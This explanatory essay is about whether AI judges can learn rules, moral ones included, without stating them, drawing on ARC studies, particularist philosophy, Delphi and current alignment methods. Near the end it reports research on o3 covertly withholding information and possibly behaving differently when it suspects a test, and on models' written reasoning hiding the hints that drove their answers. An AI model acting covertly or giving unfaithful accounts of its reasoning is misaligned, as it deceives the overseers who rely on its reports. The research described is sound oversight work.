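On the new puzzles, stating the rule as a correct program was the hardest of the five tasks for every model, with success rates of 6 to 25 per cent. Working backwards was the easiest, at 29 to 71 per cent, although the researchers checked each program on many grids and each backward solution on only one.

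Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another task was wrong, the program agreed with the answer only 21 per cent of the time. A correct program and a wrong answer are almost bound to disagree, so this figure confirms only that the wrong answers were not faithful applications of the program. It doesn't measure how often a model with a correct program went wrong.

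### The right rule and the wrong grid

The earlier study of ConceptARC produced a clearer case of models stating a rule without applying it. When the models saw the puzzles as pictures instead of numbers, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent. Beger, Yi and colleagues found that the models had trouble seeing how large the grids were. A model that miscounts the columns will produce a wrong grid even if it understands the rule.

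The same models often produced the right grid but stated a rule that didn't capture the intended concept when the puzzles were presented as numbers, and often stated the right rule but produced a wrong grid when the same puzzles were presented as pictures. A correct grid therefore didn't reliably indicate a correct rule, or vice versa.

### Ten grids for every rule

A single correct grid is also weak evidence that a model can apply a rule reliably. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids instead of the usual few. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand to make sure the examples pointed to one rule. They tested whether models could apply the rules but did not ask the models to state them.

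The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the test grids right. It solved all ten grids in 23 per cent of the puzzles, some but not all in 70 per cent, and none in 7 per cent. The 23 per cent figure lies between two extremes. If the model had grasped each puzzle's rule either completely or not at all, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63 per cent of the puzzles and none in the rest. If its success on each grid had been independent of its success on the others, it would have solved all ten in only about 1 per cent.

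Some of these failures may be slips, since one wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong. The model also did much better with some concepts than others, getting 83 per cent of the grids right for puzzles about the centre of something, but only 33 per cent for counting and 36 per cent for "same and different".

Mondorf and colleagues then examined the model's internal activity after it had read a puzzle's examples. They compared pairs of puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, with pairs that did not. In one of the later layers, the activity was more similar for the pair with the same operation 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of this effect remained when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So something inside the model corresponds to operations such as "recolour", even in puzzles with quite different rules. But the researchers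 have not shown that the model uses this activity to solve the puzzles, and it would have to do so to hold a rule in Budding's sense.

They also trained a small network from scratch on the three examples from each puzzle. It solved all ten test grids for only 2 per cent of the puzzles, probably because with so few examples it had learned rules that worked for some grids and not for others. When they trained it on 24 examples of each puzzle instead, it solved all ten for 58 per cent, more than twice as many as Qwen3.5-27B solved from three.

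## What follows for AI systems that are asked to judge

People ask AI systems to judge whether a message is cruel or whether a chatbot was right to refuse a request. No program can check these judgments the way one can check a solution to a grid puzzle, and nobody has a definition of "wrong" that most people accept. This makes morality a hard test of whether a judge can work without definitions.

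Some moral particularists think there is no such definition to find. *Moral generalists* hold that sound moral judgment depends on general principles, and particularists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) credits the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy with an especially radical form of particularism.

### Reasons that change sides

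Dancy's main argument is that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case and against it in another, a view he calls *holism* about reasons. If a remark is funny, that is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet. *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program* (Leibowitz, 2008) gives the example of a job applicant who badly wants the job. Her eagerness counts in her favour if the job is teaching philosophy, but against her if it is guarding prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused detainees.

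Dancy's position goes further than that of W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930 that certain kinds of act, such as showing gratitude, always have something in their favour. Philosophers now call such a claim a *contributory standard*. Under such a standard, a feature counts for or against an act, but other features may outweigh it. Ross thought there were true contributory standards but no useful exceptionless principles about what to do all things considered, while Dancy rejects both kinds of principle.

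Holism alone does not establish particularism, because a principle can include its own exceptions. Under the principle "If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, unless the joke is offensive or the audience is grieving", the same fact can be a reason in one case and not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that generalists point out that Kant arguably treated happiness this way, as a reason for an act only when the act is consistent with his moral law. To rule out principles altogether, a particularist must also claim that nobody could complete the list of exceptions.

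### Whether anyone could learn "right" from cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that if particularists were correct, nobody could learn what "right" means. They start with how descriptive facts affect our verdicts. When we hear that someone broke a promise, we think he acted wrongly. We change our minds when we hear that he did it to save a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. On their account, particularists hold that there is "no codifiable pattern" in how such facts lead to verdicts.

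We all learned "right" from a limited number of cases, and we can apply it to new ones. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe without using moral words, the old cases would give us no guidance about the new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that right acts must share a pattern of this kind.

The no-free-lunch theorems support part of this argument, since any person or machine that judges new acts better than chance must have a bias that suits the labels.

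However, the pattern need not be a principle. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. This implies that an enormous list describing every right act in non-moral terms would pick out all the right acts and no others. Leibowitz uses a similar example to show that a true, exceptionless statement may be too uninteresting to count as a moral principle. Such a list would not help a learner either, because someone who knew part of it could not work out the rest.

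A machine can learn rules that fall between a list of cases and a short principle, even when nobody can survey them. Valiant's guarantees require only that the rule be right about nearly all the cases that turn up, not that a person could read it. So if people can learn "right" from cases, moral verdicts must be roughly predictable from other facts in ordinary circumstances, but there may still be no exceptionless principle short enough to state. The argument is effective against the claim that right acts have no pattern, but much less so against the claim that no set of principles captures them.

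In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) answers a version of the learnability charge. He accepts for the sake of argument that we acquire moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be similar in a way that only a generalist can accept. They could instead share a similarity that only a moral word describes. For example, a child might notice that teasing a classmate and abandoning a dog are both cruel, although they have little else in common. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu defends the related claim that moral categories are "shapeless", meaning that no descriptive pattern unites their members.

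This reply is harder to give when the learner is a machine, because someone has to explain how the machine detects cruelty. Valiant's robots similarly had to recognize trunks before they could learn about elephants. If a network that receives only descriptive facts can reliably pick out cruel acts that were not in its training data, then those facts contain a pattern the network can use, whether or not people notice it.

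In *Moral Reasons* (2006), Sorush Dabbagh takes a position between the two sides. Dabbagh uses Wittgenstein's discussion of "game" to argue that people's use of moral words follows general patterns, but that these patterns emerge from practice and are not fixed in advance. This fits how people extend a word to new activities, but it leaves a developer with little to write down.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that there is more than just some pattern. A wise person, they say, can judge reliably in a full range of new situations, and they think this is possible only if a finite number of considerations can be reasons and a finite number of others can cancel or enable them in regular ways. Critics reply that this exaggerates how wise anyone is. They prefer to think of moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances. A machine learning system can similarly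 work well until its cases start coming from a different source.

### Reasonable verdicts without a prior principle

Gilbert Harman argued in 2005 that a person can be justified in a particular moral verdict without already accepting, even tacitly, a principle that implies it. He drew on statistical learning theory, in which transduction (inferring labels directly for the new cases that have come up) can be more accurate than first finding a general rule and then applying it. Harman concluded that it can be reasonable to infer directly from old cases to new ones, including moral ones. He left open whether people actually make moral judgments this way.

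His argument shows that a verdict can be reasonable even if nobody derived it from a principle. But the theory measures accuracy against correct labels, and people disagree about which moral labels are correct. Someone who learned from the verdicts generally accepted in ancient Athens would have learned to predict Athenian opinion about harming one's enemies very accurately.

Transduction also raises a question of fairness. The grocer who sorted each delivery of apples separately could call the same weight large one day and small the next without treating anyone unfairly. But if a judge decided bail partly by looking at who else was in court that day, the defendant would have a reasonable complaint, even if the method made fewer mistakes overall.

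### The Moral Case Classifier

Guarini (2013) reports in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* that Dancy pointed to neural networks to suggest how a particularist learner might work. Such networks might be able to extend old verdicts to new cases without using any general standards. The philosopher Paul Churchland explores a similar idea in *Rules*, partly because he thinks a living creature would need so many rules that it couldn't find and apply the relevant ones in real time.

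Guarini built a small network to test the suggestion. In each of its cases, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include motives, consequences or both. For example, "Jill kills Jack to make money" is impermissible, but Jill may kill Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent if this saves many innocent lives.

The network reads a case one phrase at a time through eight input units, which feed 24 hidden units. Another 24 units, called context units, copy the hidden units' activity and feed it back when the next phrase arrives, so the network can take earlier phrases into account. A single output unit then gives 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. After the network has read a case, Guarini treats the activity of the 24 hidden units as the case's position in a 24-dimensional space. He plotted 326 training and test cases this way.

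Some of them imitate a 1971 argument about abortion by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die if they disconnect themselves. She thought that if they may disconnect themselves, a woman pregnant as a result of rape may have an abortion. Some people accept the first verdict but reject the second because they think that disconnecting only allows someone to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to give these people's verdicts.

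He then examined a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it had been trained to do. But by a distance measure that accounts for the spread of each group of cases, the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

Guarini attributes this to the network processing each case in two stages. In an example with invented numbers, if the first stage gives killing a weight of −2 and each of the three freedoms +1, the total is +1, which places the case among the permissible ones. If the second stage doubles the weight of killing, the total becomes −1 and the verdict is "impermissible". In the real network, the freedoms had appeared in many permissible cases, so they still affected where the case was placed even though killing outweighed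 them in the verdict.

He therefore interprets the network as containing implicit contributory standards, such as that killing counts against an act. On this reading, the network classifies cases without anyone stating a rule, as Dancy hoped, but it still relies on standards. This might also help explain why Thomson's argument surprises people, since they may have placed the two cases close together all along without noticing.

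The experiment is weaker evidence against Dancy than this suggests. Guarini chose the verdicts, so if killing counted against every act in his examples, the network would probably learn that it does. Dancy could agree that a feature behaves consistently across a few hundred similar stories and still deny that it always will. The experiment does show that a neural network with no written rules can still have general standards.

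Guarini also insists that a standard people use in argument must be surveyable. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he imagines a principle that fills 1,000 volumes of an encyclopaedia. A computer might use it, since some operating systems have as many lines of code, but nobody could offer it to another person as a reason. He mentions one system, built by Michael and Susan Anderson, that learned a surveyable principle from examples, although only for a very limited area of medical ethics. The principle is roughly that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if the patient did not make it fully freely and it would either cause harm or sacrifice a large benefit.

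### Delphi

In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried the same approach on a far larger scale. They trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from American crowdworkers, about everyday situations described in ordinary English. When people checked its answers to new questions, they accepted 92.1 per cent. GPT-3, a much larger model without this training, scored 52.3 per cent.

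Delphi handled some changes of context well. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. It also classified exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong, so it had not simply learned that "to save your child" makes anything acceptable.

Yet when the researchers put Delphi online, members of the public soon got it to approve of genocide as long as the genocide made everybody happy. The added phrase seems to have counted strongly in favour of genocide, which no such phrase could excuse. A holist would say that pleasing people is no reason at all for genocide. Delphi had apparently learned that happiness usually counts in an act's favour, but had not learned to recognise the exceptions.

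An accuracy of 92.1 per cent was little help in predicting a failure like this, because the test questions came from the same sources as the training questions, and few people who write about everyday dilemmas ask about genocide. Users who were trying to embarrass the system asked a different mix of questions.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that the Delphi project confused what a group of crowdworkers think with what is right. In 2025, Delphi's developers described it more modestly, as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of people in the United States. They said it generalized better than ordinary language models but had limited awareness of other cultures and pervasive biases. They also argued for hybrid systems that combine learning from people's verdicts with general moral principles, an approach they traced to the philosopher John Rawls.

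### How developers now teach judgment

Developers of current chatbots use verdicts, written principles and detailed marking schemes, usually in combination.

The simplest method relies on *preference labels*. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one without having to say why, much as Justice Stewart recognised hard-core pornography without defining it. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the standard formula gives the probability that people will prefer it as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 73 per cent for a one-point lead and 88 per cent for a two-point lead. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

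In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model then uses the same principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices replace human preference labels. The final model is therefore trained partly on examples of how a model interpreted the principles, and it may learn a rule that fits those interpretations but not the principles themselves.

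A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each worth a certain number of points. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors helped write criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. A criterion might give points for advising someone to call an ambulance, or deduct points for naming a wrong dose. The few criteria that apply to a single conversation are easy to survey, but the whole collection of 48,562 different criteria is not. This approach should appeal to particularists more than a single definition of a good medical answer would, because the doctors decided afresh what mattered in each case.

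### What the companies write about rules and ethical words

In the new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulator to argue away. But it notes that rules fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly. Anthropic also worries that training a model always to recommend professional help, even to people it would not benefit, might teach it more broadly that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

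The constitution nevertheless contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one against helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic argues that firm rules make most sense where mistakes would be very harmful or where a model's judgment might not be robust. For most other decisions, the constitution gives an unranked list of considerations to weigh, such as privacy, creativity and the protection of vulnerable people. This approach resembles Ross's contributory standards more than Dancy's particularism.

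Anthropic does not define "good" or "ethical". It says it means whatever these words ordinarily mean, and leaves open what that is. A follower of Socrates would object that this assumes Claude has already learned the right meanings from how people use the words. Wittgenstein would probably doubt that Anthropic had an alternative.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, relies more on an order of authority. Some rules bind the model whatever anyone tells it. Developers and users can change others within limits, and many of the rest are defaults that the context can override. The document illustrates its rules with sample requests, each followed by a good and a bad answer. It tells models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. OpenAI defines particular kinds of forbidden content more closely than Anthropic defines "ethical",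 but it too uses words such as "harm" that somebody has to interpret.

Philosophers distinguish moral principles that serve as *standards*, which explain what makes acts right, from those that serve as *guides*, which help people act well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the standard "buy low and sell high", which explains success on the stock market but is useless as advice, with the guide "have a diversified portfolio". Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI have written in these documents is meant to guide. A guide can be useful without being a definition, and Anthropic can write a good one without knowing what makes an act right.

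### Training on verdicts against training on principles

Several experiments compare training on overall verdicts with training on written criteria. Most of them concern helpfulness or medical advice, where people disagree less than they do about ethics.

In 2025, Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues trained a small language model to follow instructions by turning each instruction into a checklist and rewarding the model for satisfying the items. They also trained versions of the model with existing reward models, which give each answer one overall score. Only checklist training improved the model on all five tests. It gained 4 percentage points on one test of following instructions, 6 on another, and 3 on a test of general quality.

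Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, found something similar in the same year. They trained a model to answer medical questions, using rewards from another model that either checked each criterion in a rubric or gave the answer a single mark. The version trained with rubrics scored up to about 30 per cent higher on HealthBench. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the comparison may favour that version somewhat.

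These results suggest that breaking a judgment into parts gives a learner better feedback, as it did in Rivest and Sloan's lessons on tax dependents. The results don't show that a model needs a definition of the whole. In both experiments, a grader still had to recognize whether an answer met each item.

Very general principles can also work. In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a list of specific principles with roughly one, that the model should do what is best for humanity. The largest models they trained became harmless assistants that expressed no desire for power, although more detailed principles gave better control over particular kinds of harm. Nobody had defined "best for humanity", but the models had presumably learned enough about how people use such words from the text they were first trained on.

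OpenAI has tried teaching models the principles themselves. In *deliberative alignment*, which it described in December 2024, a model first answers requests with the relevant policy in its prompt and reasons about how the policy applies. Developers keep the best answers, remove the policy from the prompts, and train the model to produce the same reasoning, so the model has to recall the policy and apply it.

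In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, used this method with a short set of principles against acting covertly. OpenAI's o3 model secretly did something it should not, such as withholding information, in 13 per cent of test situations before the training and 0.4 per cent after. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness accounted for part of the drop, so the drop does not necessarily show that the model learned the principles.

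### Checking a judge that cannot state its rule

People often want a judge to be predictable as well as accurate. The philosopher Brad Hooker has argued that it would be hard to trust committed particularists, because nobody could tell in advance what they would do. Anyone who relies on an AI judge has the same problem if neither the judge nor its developers can state its rule, though there are still several ways to learn about the judge.

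*Held-out tests* measure how often the judge agrees with trusted verdicts on cases it did not see in training. If it makes no mistakes on 300 cases chosen at random from one source, we can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong about less than 1 per cent of cases from that source. This holds for any kind of judge, including one that nobody understands. But the result does not apply to cases from other sources, as Delphi's users discovered, and it depends on the trusted verdicts being right. The test also gives every mistake the same weight, whether it is about genocide or mowing the lawn.

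*Contrast cases* differ in just one feature, such as an applicant's sex or whether a lie protects someone. They can reveal which features affect a verdict. Suppose cases have 20 yes/no features. If each feature always counted the same way, a tester could find out which ones a judge counted in favour by changing each of them once. If Dancy is right, a feature may count in favour in one context and against in another, and the other 19 features can combine in 524,288 ways. A tester can try only a few of these. Contrast cases are therefore much better at proving that a judge uses a feature it shouldn't than at proving that it never does. One pair of applicants who differ only in sex and get different verdicts shows that the judge is sometimes biased.

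A judge's stated reasons let people argue with a verdict and predict other verdicts, which they can then check. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an application is that it was late, the model should accept the same application with an earlier date. But the stated reasons may not be the real ones. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions that contained hints about the answer, and examined cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why testers should check a model's stated reasons against its other verdicts before relying on those reasons.

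Even an accurate reason covers only part of what produced the verdict. Guarini calculates that 100 cases allow a million comparisons of the form "this case is more like that one than like the other". Nobody could consider them all. He thinks people arguing by analogy should instead point to a few similarities, say why those matter, and explain away the apparent differences. If a system reported only that one verdict fitted its past decisions better than another, he thinks the report would be of little use to someone who wanted to know whether the verdict was right.

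Inspecting a system's internal representations can reveal information missing from its verdicts and reasons. Guarini's network gave the same answer, "impermissible", for killing out of greed and for killing to escape an imposed burden. He had to look at its hidden units to see that it placed the second case nearer to the permissible ones. He suggests that such information might help predict which verdicts a person is likely to change during an argument. Developers could use it similarly to find cases where a small change might reverse a system's answer.

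Researchers have to alter a pattern inside a network to find out whether it causes the network's verdicts, as Meng and colleagues did with GPT-J. This is fairly easy for a network with 24 hidden units and stories about two people. A large language model has far more internal activity, and researchers usually have to decide what to look for before they start. If they search for a representation of deception and find one that influences the model's answers, they learn something important about how it judges deception, but they may miss whatever makes it approve of genocide when everybody is happy.
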